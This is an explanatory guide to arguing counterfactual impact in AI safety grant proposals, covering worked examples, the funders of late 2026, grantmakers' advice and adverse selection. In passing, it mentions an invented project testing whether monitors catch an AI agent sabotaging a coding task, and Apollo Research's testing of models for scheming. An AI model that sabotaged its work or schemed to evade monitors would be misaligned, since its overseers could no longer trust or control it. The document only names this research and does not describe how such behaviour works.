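# Arguing counterfactual impact in AI safety grant proposals

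## What the question measures and which funders matter

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. The idea applies to any charity, but funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, give it unusual weight. These funders pay for a large part of the world's AI safety work, which includes research, policy and training meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Applicants who ask them for a salary or project budget can expect to be asked, in some form, what would happen if the funder said no.

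Written as a sum, the definition is short:

counterfactual impact = value with the grant − value without the grant

Most proposals describe at length the value they expect with the grant. Describing the value without it takes more thought, because nobody can observe that outcome if the grant is awarded. Applicants also tend to conflate three separate issues when they try to describe it.

Counterfactual impact depends on whether the project would happen without this grant and whether someone else would do similar work. Without the grant, another funder might pay for the project, the applicant might live on savings while doing it, or a smaller version might go ahead at weekends. Even a project that depends entirely on one grant can add little if another team is a few months from the same result. The term "replaceability" covers both someone else funding the project and someone else doing the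 same work.

Counterfactual impact also depends on opportunity cost, meaning what the money and the applicant's time would otherwise achieve. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, defines the opportunity cost of money in its donor guide, *Grantmaking approach*, as the value of the best available alternative use. In its plans for a new AI fund, EA Funds says that people who cannot get funding in time may start a PhD or take a secure job instead, and either may be worth something to AI safety. A proposal that shows only that no other funder is interested leaves out most of this.

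### A worked example

Suppose an independent researcher asks a first funder for $60,000, to spend a year on a project worth 100 units. A unit here is a fixed amount of whatever the funder cares about, such as a small reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe. All the numbers are invented. If the first funder says no, there are three possible outcomes:

| Without the grant | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
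|---|---|---|---|
| A second funder pays in full | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| The researcher does the work in the evenings, at a third of its value | 20% | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| The researcher takes an unrelated job, worth nothing to the goal | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | 56.7 |

With the grant, the project is worth 100 units, so the grant adds 100 − 56.7 = 43.3. An applicant who claimed all 100 would overstate the grant's effect more than twofold. One who counted the second funder but not the evenings would claim 50, which is still too high.

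That sum leaves out what happens to the second funder's money. In the half of cases where the second funder would have paid, a grant from the first funder leaves the second with $60,000 to spend on something else. This is displaced funding, or "funging" in grantmakers' slang, and it counts in the grant's favour. Suppose either funder could get 80 units by spending $60,000 elsewhere. Displaced funding then adds 0.5 × 80 = 40 units, but the first funder is certain to lose the 80 units from its own next-best grant. (In practice, that 80 corresponds roughly to the funder's funding bar, the lowest assessed quality at which it still makes a grant.) The table below compares this case with one in which the second funder's other grants are worth only 20 units.

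| | Second funder's other grants worth 80 | Second funder's other grants worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value the grant adds to the project | +43.3 | +43.3 |
| Displaced funding | +40 | +10 |
| First funder's opportunity cost | −80 | −80 |
| Net result | +3.3 | −26.7 |

The researcher, the project and the odds of finding another funder are the same in both columns, so the result depends on what the displaced funding would buy. If the second funder's other grants are worth less than the break-even point of 73.3 units, the first funder should keep its money for something else.

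This affects how much anyone should worry about replaceability. Suppose evening work is not an option, so the researcher either finds the second funder or takes the unrelated job, and both funders' alternatives are still worth 80 units. The grant then gains 20 units if there is no chance of a second funder, 10 if the chance is 50%, and 2 if it is 90%. The gain shrinks towards zero but never becomes a loss, because a grant that wasn't needed frees the second funder to spend the same amount equally well elsewhere. EA Funds suggests that if a project was likely to reach its funding goal anyway, it may be better to let the other party pay and look for something else to fund. By this arithmetic, that advice is strongest when the first funder expects to use the money better than the other party would.

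The example leaves out other people's work and assumes the researcher's fallback job has no value. If another team will produce 40 of the 100 units regardless, the project is worth 60, the grant adds 26 instead of 43.3, and the net result in the first column falls from a gain of 3.3 to a loss of 14. If instead the fallback is a job in AI safety worth 20 units, the value without the grant rises by 6 and the net result is a loss of 2.7. So a grant can be a poor use of money even if the applicant is right that nobody else would have paid.

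### The funders in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017, was for years the best-known source of small AI safety grants. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000, so the $60,000 request above is fairly ordinary in size. The fund's managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were closing it.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the departing managers explained that they had other projects that seemed more valuable, and that full-time grantmaking leaves too little contact with the work itself to form deep views about it. They were not short of money. Some of this manager's favourite grants, such as those to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy advocacy, also created legal and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The manager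 added that few others made AI safety grants in 2017, whereas several grantmakers now run large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and field-building. The chance of finding a second funder, as in the example, has therefore probably risen a good deal since the LTFF opened.

The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining balance for existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has a new full-time team led by Lowe Lundin, takes applications at any time, and plans to make grants typically below $150,000.

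*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, describes Coefficient Giving as the biggest funder in the field, though Coefficient Giving also provides most of 80,000 Hours' funding. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it announced the new name as part of a plan to advise many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money had come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that by November 2025.

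Manifund and Lightcone Commons are platforms through which other people give money. On Manifund, applicants post proposals publicly, and the money comes from individual donors or from regrantors, who spend budgets given to them by donors at their own discretion. Applicants can use Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, to look up who has funded similar work.

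Lightcone Commons opened in 2026 under Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. It uses the S-process, in which evaluators and funders state how much they value funding for each project and software works out who pays for what. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected $15 million to $25 million to pass through the first round, with Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the funders. Lightcone Commons has since settled that round's grants.

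These funders share some money and applications. Moskovitz's money reaches projects through Coefficient Giving, and he was also due to contribute about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. The LTFF put about $2 million into the same round. The platform also imported live applications from the LTFF, where applicants allowed it, and took in others from Manifund. This overlap affects the 50% in the example. If three funders each have a 30% chance of saying yes and decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 66%, but it may be little better than 30% if they share money, evaluators and opinions.

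### Why funders expect more money, and what is scarce

Much of the new money would come from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three pools of giving that depend on the company's share price. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged stock worth roughly $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts could add about $53 billion. These estimates date from when the shares traded near $95. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's filing describes those promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

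The OpenAI Foundation is another source of funding besides Anthropic. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, put the foundation's 26% share of OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. She estimates that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in intended giving, and expects much of the early spending to fund efforts to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

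There are good reasons to discount these figures. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that the rich gave away about 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth, compared with about 10% in Ransohoff's estimate, though the same contributor thought the total could also turn out far too low. Nobody knows how the money will be divided between AI safety and causes such as global health or animal welfare. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and AI company employees have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would shrink the first and second funders' budgets at the same time.

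Even so, several funders already plan as though money will stop being the main constraint, and they disagree about what will replace it. EA Funds says the field has too few organisations that can take the money, hire people and run projects. Coefficient Giving seems to agree at least in part, since its *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to start new AI safety initiatives. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, stresses the grantmakers instead. He estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and soon more than a billion. 80,000 Hours likewise warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there is too little capacity to assess projects.

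Some of this comes from organisations that are recruiting or raising money, which gives them an interest in calling their own function the bottleneck. The departing LTFF manager's view is a useful check on such claims. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the largest obstacle to spending billions well, and would rather improve the field's ability to notice important things it has underrated.

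If money is plentiful, the $60,000 example changes in two ways that have opposite effects on the net gain. Suppose good projects become so scarce that $60,000 buys only 30 units elsewhere for either funder. With the original probabilities, the net gain rises from 3.3 units to 28.3. But more money should also make a second funder easier to find. If that chance rises to 80%, with 10% each for the evening work and the unrelated job, the grant adds only 16.7 units to the project, down from 43.3. Displaced funding adds 24 and the first funder's opportunity cost is 30, so the net gain is 10.7. This is still above the original 3.3, so funding the project is a better decision than before, even though the project is easier to replace.

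Much of that money has yet to arrive. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million, and EA Funds believes there are good uses for several times as much. It also says that many institutional funders do not make grants as small as $25,000, even though a grant of that size often decides whether a pilot runs. A small fund's money may therefore still have a high opportunity cost this winter, and its applicants may have trouble finding a second funder.

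## The case for asking, and how applicants can answer

### Why funders ask

Funders ask about counterfactual impact because their money is limited. In its guide for donors, EA Funds argues that grantmakers should compare a grant with the alternatives, however good it looks by itself. A grant that is "just displacing someone else's money" has not achieved much. Grantmakers have to ask about counterfactual impact to judge how much is lost, which depends on what the other funder does with the freed money, as in the $60,000 example.

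EA Funds applies similar reasoning to projects that already have money. Many could easily use another dollar but not another ten million, so grantmakers should consider what extra money would do, not only how well a project spends its current budget. A team with an excellent record can fail this test if it cannot hire fast enough to use more money. EA Funds presents these ideas as aids to judgement, and its grantmakers may not do explicit calculations for every grant.

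In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* showed donors how a shortage of money was changing the fund's decisions. One fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others sometimes added scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them (30%). The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because donations had fallen while applications had become better and more numerous.

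To show what extra donations would buy, the fund's managers blended real applications into fictional ones and sorted them by how much the fund would have to raise over six months to fund each one. It would need about $1 million to fund a $120,000 stipend for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It would need about $5 million to fund a recent master's graduate, at $75,000, to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months. It would need $7.5 million to fund an $85,000 grant to a computer scientist whose previous grant had produced no substantial results.

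The 2.9 threshold fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels, so the master's graduate might have received funding in June but not in August. Linch Zhang, who wrote the account with the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, described a common borderline request in which a strong student or recent graduate wants to do research that a mentor likes but the fund's managers do not. Zhang thought such requests were typically just above the threshold used before November 2022 and a bit below its replacement.

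The fund's answer to such a request could change even if the request did not, because the fund had better uses for the money. If it paid for something another funder would have covered, someone like the master's graduate went without funding. The account was also a fundraising appeal, and it acknowledges that its scores were imprecise for applications far from the threshold. That imprecision matters less here because the applications excluded by a higher bar are those near the threshold.

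### Questions funders answer for themselves

A funder can care a great deal about the counterfactual without asking applicants to argue it. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) is adapted from guidance that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave its programme officers. Officers were to consider who else could fund a project and why nobody else was doing so. If another funder seemed an obvious fit, they tried to ask that funder directly. Levine explains that this was partly to save money and partly because the other funder might know of a problem that Open Philanthropy had missed. These questions were not in the standard template for grant write-ups, and officers did not have to answer every one.

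Levine also worried that a well-funded organisation might propose a project the funder will like but that it already intends to do, so that the grant really pays for something else. Levine called this "fungibility". Because the grant would displace the organisation's own money rather than another funder's, rejections from other funders would not show that the project needs the grant. The organisation has to explain why it cannot use the money it has. If it could but prefers to spend on other things, Open Philanthropy would want to know why the organisation values the project less and whether it would do the work well.

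Manifund (2025) gave its regrantors a simpler test: good grants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to a project that the regrantor finds through their own network before Open Philanthropy or another large funder knows about it. Manifund said that it and its donors were not keen to displace Open Philanthropy's money, but it warned regrantors not to overthink this. A large funder might know about a project but be unable to support it because of reputational risk, or might be wrong about its value. On size, Manifund reasoned that large funders probably already knew about any group that had raised $1 million or more, so it was less excited by a grant to MATS, a research training programme, than by grants to individual researchers there.

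Manifund judged its own record in a similar way in *Regranting in 2026* (2026). It called $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, "less exciting" than some other successes because other funders had already given $2 million. It also picked out a $7,200 grant that let Rob Long spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose these cases while raising money, so they are better evidence of how it thinks about grants than of how often it is right.

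Most AI safety funding doesn't go through general applications. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, six of which accept them. It estimates that those six will give about $142 million in 2026, out of roughly $1.85 billion for all 13, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $1 billion of the total. Its *Apply for Funding* page says it finds most of its grants through its own research and rarely funds unsolicited proposals, although it runs several open calls. So for much of the field's money, grantmakers will work out the counterfactual themselves, partly from what other people tell them.

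### What funders ask applicants

Much of what funders publish for applicants contains no counterfactual question. The clearest such question is in BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*. BlueDot runs AI safety courses and now also makes grants. By November 2026 it had awarded $5.3 million across 84 of these grants to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants submit a simple budget that says what the funding would change. BlueDot wants to know whether a grant would affect the timing, focus, ambition or quality of the move, or the chance of it happening at all. It does not require the move to be impossible without its money.

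BlueDot took over from a Coefficient Giving programme in September 2026, and the older programme's rule was narrower. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* sought applications "where our funding would make a difference", meaning those from people who could not find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding came with serious restrictions, such as teaching duties during a degree. It might reject promising applicants who had equivalent support.

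BlueDot's wording suits many cases better because it also covers what applicants would do on their own. Bryce Cai, a past recipient featured by Coefficient Giving, estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without the grant. This modest claim is easier to believe than a claim that he would have given up.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, did not list counterfactual impact as a criterion. It named theory of change (how a project is supposed to reduce risk), track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale, and said the list was not exhaustive. Under scale, however, it said that other funders should ideally pay for projects costing less than $200,000 a year, though it still welcomed smaller projects that other funders had rejected. An applicant seeking $60,000 therefore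 had good reason to mention which funders had already rejected the project.

Two of Coefficient Giving's still-open calls also state no counterfactual criterion. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says only that the form covers the applicant, any organisation or project, and the planned activities. The other call, Project Tailwind, is for founders and starts at $200,000. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* strongly advises founders to talk to anyone who may already be working on their idea. Some may then decide to propose a new team at an existing organisation. This advice addresses the part of replaceability that applicants most easily forget, that other people may be doing the same work.

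Some funders ask applicants for facts rather than an argument about counterfactual impact. The Meta charity funding circle, a group of donors who fund work such as fundraising, career support and field-building, asks whether applicants have received money from EA Funds or Open Philanthropy, or plan to seek it for an overlapping period. On Manifund, applicants set a minimum amount and a deadline, and receive the money if donors offer at least that much by the deadline. The minimum gives donors some idea of what would happen if the project raised less.

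EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* lists common questions for applicants, including whether a smaller request has a better chance, but none about what would happen without a grant. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* tells donors more about this, saying that small first grants are often all-or-nothing. EA Funds has an interest in persuading donors of this, and it will not be true of every project. If it is true of an applicant's project, the applicant should say so and explain why less money would not be enough.

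### Advice from grantmakers

In *Any tips on applying for EA funding?*, Eevee (2024) was planning to seek money for independent AI safety research. Parikh's tips in reply included explaining why a grant would be better than applying for a job, internship or training programme. He added that a grant might even be worse if the applicant is not yet ready for those. He also suggested describing any tests of the plan so far. None of this was compulsory, but he found that applications often improved once people had considered it.

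Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has also been a Manifund regrantor, thinks an independent project by someone without a research record is fairly unlikely to produce impactful research. He thinks most of the benefit comes from what that person learns and from finding out whether the work suits them. If so, an applicant who could join a good training programme has to explain what a year of working alone would teach them that the programme would not.

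Parikh's first tip was to apply to several funders where possible. This surprised Nanda, who could see why it helped the applicant but not why it mattered to a grantmaker. Levine's account suggests that another funder can notice something the first has missed. Another reason is that if a second funder pays, the first can spend its money elsewhere.

The more funders an applicant asks, the more likely it is that one of them will pay, and the less difference any single grant makes to the project. But a sensible funder should not reward an applicant for deliberately asking only one funder, because asking only one makes the project more dependent on a single decision without making it any better.

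Michael Aird, then a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, recommended that applicants tell each funder about the others. In *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* (MichaelA, 2021), he described a project that the EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy had both approved, for different amounts. The two funders then agreed who would pay for what. Without disclosure, they might both have paid for the same work.

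Aird also suggested giving a range of budgets. An applicant might say that $3,000 for a laptop matters most, but that $10,000 would make further work possible. Levine gives a reason to include larger amounts, which is that many grantees ask for too little, and asking what they would do with twice the money often led to a much better grant. *Grant applications and grand narratives* warns of the opposite mistake. Its author applied for money to review the literature on stimulants and, prompted by the form, began describing a testing protocol they had no wish to develop. It is safest for applicants to offer only versions of the project that they would want to carry out.

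### A sample answer

Suppose the $60,000 project tests whether automated monitors detect when an AI agent sabotages a long coding task. The researcher is applying to the Transformative AI Fund in December 2026. The details below are invented, including the other funders' responses.

> If I raise nothing, I will start a software job in March and probably drop the project, with perhaps a 40% chance of doing a third of it in the evenings. I must answer the employer by 12 February. $20,000 would pay for four months and a pilot of 20 tests. $60,000 would pay for a year, all 100 tests and results on six models. BlueDot is considering the same $60,000 request, and I put the chance that it will agree at about half. If it does, I will withdraw this application. The GTR AI Safety Fund said no in November. One university group is building similar tests for short tasks. Its lead told me they have no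 plans for tasks longer than a day.

A weaker answer might read like this:

> This project is unlikely to happen without your support. AI safety is severely underfunded, and very few people work on this problem. I have applied to other funders but cannot rely on them. A full grant would let me work on this full time, and could lead to further funding, a team and eventually a new organisation.

The weaker answer could fit almost any application. The fund can't learn from "unlikely to happen" what the researcher would do instead. In the first answer, the researcher names a job and admits that some of the work might get done anyway. That admission makes the grant look less important, but it gives the fund information it can use. With an even chance of money from BlueDot, the researcher's odds are the same as in the earlier worked example.

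The $20,000 option lets the fund compare a pilot with the full grant. It might prefer to pay for the pilot and decide about the other 80 tests after seeing the results. If four months' work would produce nothing useful, the researcher should say so instead of inventing a pilot. The weaker answer mentions only a full grant, then adds a team and an organisation that nobody asked for and the researcher may not want.

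Naming the other funders lets the Transformative AI Fund contact them and avoid paying twice. A single rejection is weak evidence against a proposal, though disclosing it could make a grantmaker wonder what the GTR AI Safety Fund knew, a problem called adverse selection. Tom Barnes, a grantmaker at the EA Infrastructure Fund, describes the application process as extremely noisy and advises applicants to be open about weaknesses. Hiding a rejection may not work, because these funders talk to each other a lot.

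The date matters because EA Funds accepts that some projects may not happen at all if money comes too slowly. It also has to be realistic, since the Transformative AI Fund's stated response time is six to eight weeks, and in November the fund warned of longer delays on its form. Someone who applies in early December and needs an answer by 12 February has a fair chance of getting one in time, but someone who needs it by 20 December should probably look elsewhere. BlueDot's career grants take about 12 days on average, and its Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000, take about five.

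The second answer's claim that "very few people work on this problem" could mean that the problem is neglected or that others have looked at it and found it unpromising. The first answer names the closest group and says what that group does not plan to do, which the fund can check with one email. It would be stronger if it also explained why longer tasks need separate tests.

The probabilities are its least certain parts. The researcher knows a good deal about the software job but very little about how BlueDot will decide, so "about half" is close to a guess. Without a better basis for the number, the researcher could leave it out and say only that the application is pending.

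## The criticism that the answer cannot be estimated

### What the applicant knows and has reason to say

The researcher in the sample answer could only guess what BlueDot would decide, and the fund reading that answer can't guess much better. The fund also can't check the answer directly later, because it sees only what follows from the decision it made.

The estimate is harder when several funders are deciding at the same time, because one funder's decision can change another's. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) describes Gavin Leech's request for $8,000 to $17,000 to update his review of AI safety research. Two Manifund regrantors quickly gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after hearing of the proposal through a post by Manifund, and other donors gave $12,000. Estimating the effect of the first $9,000 requires knowing whether the later donors would have given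 less without it, because it attracted them to the project, or more, because the project would have had a larger funding gap.

The applicant knows best what they would do if refused, but benefits from saying that the project would not go ahead without the grant. *Grant applications and grand narratives* warns that the people best at telling grantmakers what they want to hear are those who "feel no constraint to be truthful". An applicant who admits having a fallback may be competing with others who don't mention theirs.

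Such claims are open to some doubt when the project is strong. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Linch Zhang of the LTFF wrote that if one grantmaker turned down the best applications, another would probably fund them. The fund ran short of money in 2023, so later applicants may have been less likely to find another funder.

Some evidence is harder to fake than a statement on a form. A dated job offer has to come from an employer, and it shows when the applicant must decide, though not whether they would take the job. A funder can confirm a rejection with whoever sent it. Unpaid work takes months, and the funder can look at the results.

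Willingness to work unpaid can also count against an applicant. Suppose two researchers propose the same 100-unit project and neither has another possible funder. If refused funding, one would do a third of the work in the evenings and the other would drop it. The grant adds 66.7 units in the first case and 100 in the second, so a funder who considered only this figure would choose the person less attached to the work. A researcher who could live on savings and do the whole project anyway would come last, because the grant would add nothing.

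That sum leaves out the researcher's savings, which are also displaced money and might otherwise pay for another year of research. It also leaves out that someone who would persist without pay may be more likely to finish the project with a grant, which raises the value of funding it. But savings make it easier to build up a record of unpaid work, and a researcher who has rent to pay may be just as committed without having such a record. It seems fairer to judge unpaid work by its quality, and to ask what the applicant could afford to do, than to treat hours worked as a measure of commitment.

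Funders also affect what future applicants will say. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) draws on his work advising donors, though he notes that many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience. He argues that a grantmaker who is easy to mislead wastes some money and also encourages people to try. He would give up a little value to avoid this, for instance by not rewarding people who hold back an opportunity until it is urgent. By the same logic, a funder who always favoured applicants with no fallback would give people a reason to hide one or avoid arranging one.

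### Adverse selection

An applicant who writes "no one else will fund this" also gives the funder evidence about the project's quality. Suppose half of all projects are good, and another funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. For 100 projects, that funder's decisions would be as follows.

| Other funder's decision | Good projects | Bad projects | Chance that a project is good |
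|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Rejected | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A project that the other funder rejected has a 20% chance of being good, while one it never saw still has a 50% chance. A second rejection by an equally accurate, independent funder would lower the 20% to about 6%. If the second funder copied the first, the chance would stay at 20%.

A funder often knows only that a project has no money, not whether another funder rejected it. If the other funder looked at just half of the 100 projects, 75 would still need funding and 30 of those would be good, so an unfunded project would have a 40% chance of being good. A rejection also means less if the other funder's judgement is poor. If that funder accepts 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, a project it rejects has a 40% chance of being good. But a rejection from a careful funder who knows the field should worry the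 next funder.

Stein-Perlman describes this as mostly a case of the winner's curse, the tendency in auctions for the highest bidder to be whoever has most overestimated the prize. If others could fund a project, one funder's money makes the difference only when all the others have said no. To the extent that they know things this funder doesn't, the funder should think less of the project. Stein-Perlman's usual remedy is to ask the others why they declined, although they may be unable to share all their reasons.

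"No one else will fund this" helps an applicant only if other funders have not looked at the project, or cannot fund it for reasons unrelated to its quality. Joel Becker, the regrantor who funded Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, gives examples of projects other funders had not looked at in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He says Long and two other people would not have asked for any funding without him.

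Becker also helped fund ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Richardson reports that Becker thought philanthropists avoided China partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. Funders also turn down projects because they lack money or evaluators. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander told unsuccessful applicants that most of the time he just didn't have enough money. He passed on several AI alignment applications that he had been unable to evaluate fully. An applicant who mentions a rejection like this should also give the reason for it.

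Other rejections should discourage a funder. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) gives disguised accounts of applications that the LTFF or another central funder rejected, many of which later found money elsewhere. One academic proposed a line of research that the application called new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was already common in that subfield. In another case, a funder that had also rejected the applicant told Zhang about serious problems with the project leader's professional competence. Some private donors backed projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and they could pay faster, but in several of those cases the LTFF had already rejected the project.

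One of Zhang's examples points the other way. While Zhang was investigating minor warning signs about an applicant, another grantmaker funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Zhang chose the examples partly because they involved possible harm, and says most rejections happen because the expected results don't justify the cost. The examples are good evidence that other funders sometimes know something important, but they don't show how often.

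Austin Chen of Manifund replied that this kind of funding may be more like investing in very young startups, where an investor can accept 99 failures for one enormous success. Jeff Kaufman objected that a startup investor can lose only the money, whereas a bad grant can do harm, for example by paying someone to do outreach that puts people off.

Chen answered that it depends on how many projects help or harm, and by how much. If 100 projects include one worth +1,000, four worth −100 and 95 worth about nothing, funding them all gains 600. If two are instead worth +1,000 and three −1,000, funding them all loses 1,000, and careful screening matters much more. His intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm.

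If Chen is right, even a rejected project can be worth funding. Suppose a good project is worth ten times what the same money would buy elsewhere, and a bad one is worth nothing. A project with a 20% chance of being good is then worth twice the alternative on average, so the funder should fund it. If a good project is worth only three times the alternative, the average falls to 0.6 times the alternative, and the funder should decline even if the project will certainly end without the grant.

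Checking with other funders has its own drawbacks. Chen thought it worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, and had done it for two of roughly 20 Manifund grants. Zhang would tell other funders what an outside expert had said about an applicant's work, but would not tell them only that a proposal had fallen below the LTFF's threshold. That limit seems sensible, because funders who copy each other's scores will also copy any mistakes in them.

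### The first grant to Timaeus

A funder can also look back at grants that went well. One example from Manifund is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Four regrantors gave the team about $143,000 in August 2023. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

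Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grant like an early investment in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a return of about 53 times. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all of Manifund's regranting to date.

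The 20% is an assumption, which Manifund calls conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the $160 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. If only the guaranteed $108 million counts, the same method gives a 36-fold return and a value of about $5.2 million, which no longer exceeds the regranting budget.

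A bigger problem is that this method counts money raised as impact. The $160 million is a cost to Coefficient Giving, which could have spent it on something else. Crediting Timaeus with part of what Resolution achieves requires knowing whether Resolution would have formed without Timaeus. The other founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and might have started something similar, perhaps with a smaller grant.

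Someone would first have to know whether the $143,000 created Timaeus or only brought it forward. The public record suggests that the grant mostly brought it forward. In *Announcing Timaeus*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) say they began planning the organisation in June 2023, two months before the grant. In their Manifund proposal, they said they had no other funding yet but had sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF gave them $455,000 later that autumn. Richardson, writing for Manifund in 2025, thought they would probably have received their later funding regardless, and credited the regrantors with bringing Timaeus into existence "several months sooner".

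Jesse Hoogland, its co-founder, agrees that the grant let the team start months earlier. He is also "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in winning the SFF money, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. If he is right, the SFF grant is weak evidence of what would have happened without Manifund. Hoogland knew the team's plans better than any outsider, but he cannot know how SFF would have decided otherwise, and he was praising a funder that had helped him.

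A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on what would have happened without the grant. About 32 months passed between the launch of Timaeus in October 2023 and the news of the merger. If the grant only brought everything forward by four months, it accounts for about an eighth of the work done in that time. If there was also a 30% chance that Timaeus would never have started without the grant, the share rises to about 39%. The four months and the 30% are invented, and neither share allows for dividing the credit with other funders.

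Even an eighth could make this an excellent grant. The grant cost little, and Manifund argues that a few months matter a great deal when AI is moving so fast. One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland, so he knew things about the team that a funder could not learn from the proposal. That makes adverse selection less of a worry than it would be for a stranger reading it.

### Measured evidence from science funding

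Comparing similar applicants who did and did not receive grants gives better evidence of a grant's effect than a single success does. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison in 2011 for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using applications from 1980 to 2000. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds the best-scoring ones first until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff should therefore be similar, so later differences between them probably come from the grant.

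Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 7%. One likely explanation is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the result reflects how replaceable an NIH grant was more than it reflects how little research funding achieves.

Estimates of the effect vary between studies. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared successful and rejected applicants in medicine in Russia and found no effect on the number of articles, citations or higher doctoral dissertations. It also reviewed earlier studies and found that their results differed widely. In one, physicists who won grants gained an average of six more articles than those who did not. Few of these comparisons can rule out that the winners were already better or more ambitious.

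These results apply only loosely to small AI safety grants. An established NIH applicant usually has a salary, a laboratory and other places to apply, while someone leaving a job for a $60,000 project may have none of these. Jacob and Lefgren's separate study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, which are closer to a grant for an individual, also found about one extra publication in five years, but that was an increase of about 20%. Publication counts also leave out much of what small grants are meant to achieve, such as a career change or finding out whether research suits someone. Comparing applicants near the funding line also provides little evidence about the strongest applicants.

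The LTFF's old scores would suit a study of this kind. An application that averaged 2.7 would have passed in June 2023 and failed in August, because the threshold rose in between. A researcher with access to the records could ask applicants on both sides of the threshold what they did next, including whether those without a grant found another funder, worked unpaid or left the field. The sample would be small, since the fund made only a few hundred grants a year. The answers would still be self-reports, but they would describe past events, which are much easier to check than predictions in an application.

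### Why a rough estimate can still help

Stein-Perlman puts numbers on his own decisions whenever he can, but thinks most people are right not to. He finds their rough calculations are often terrible and much worse than intuition. He suggests they keep a few projects of similar value in mind and compare new ones with those. A funder could assess fallbacks the same way, by comparing an applicant with people it turned down whose later work it knows about.

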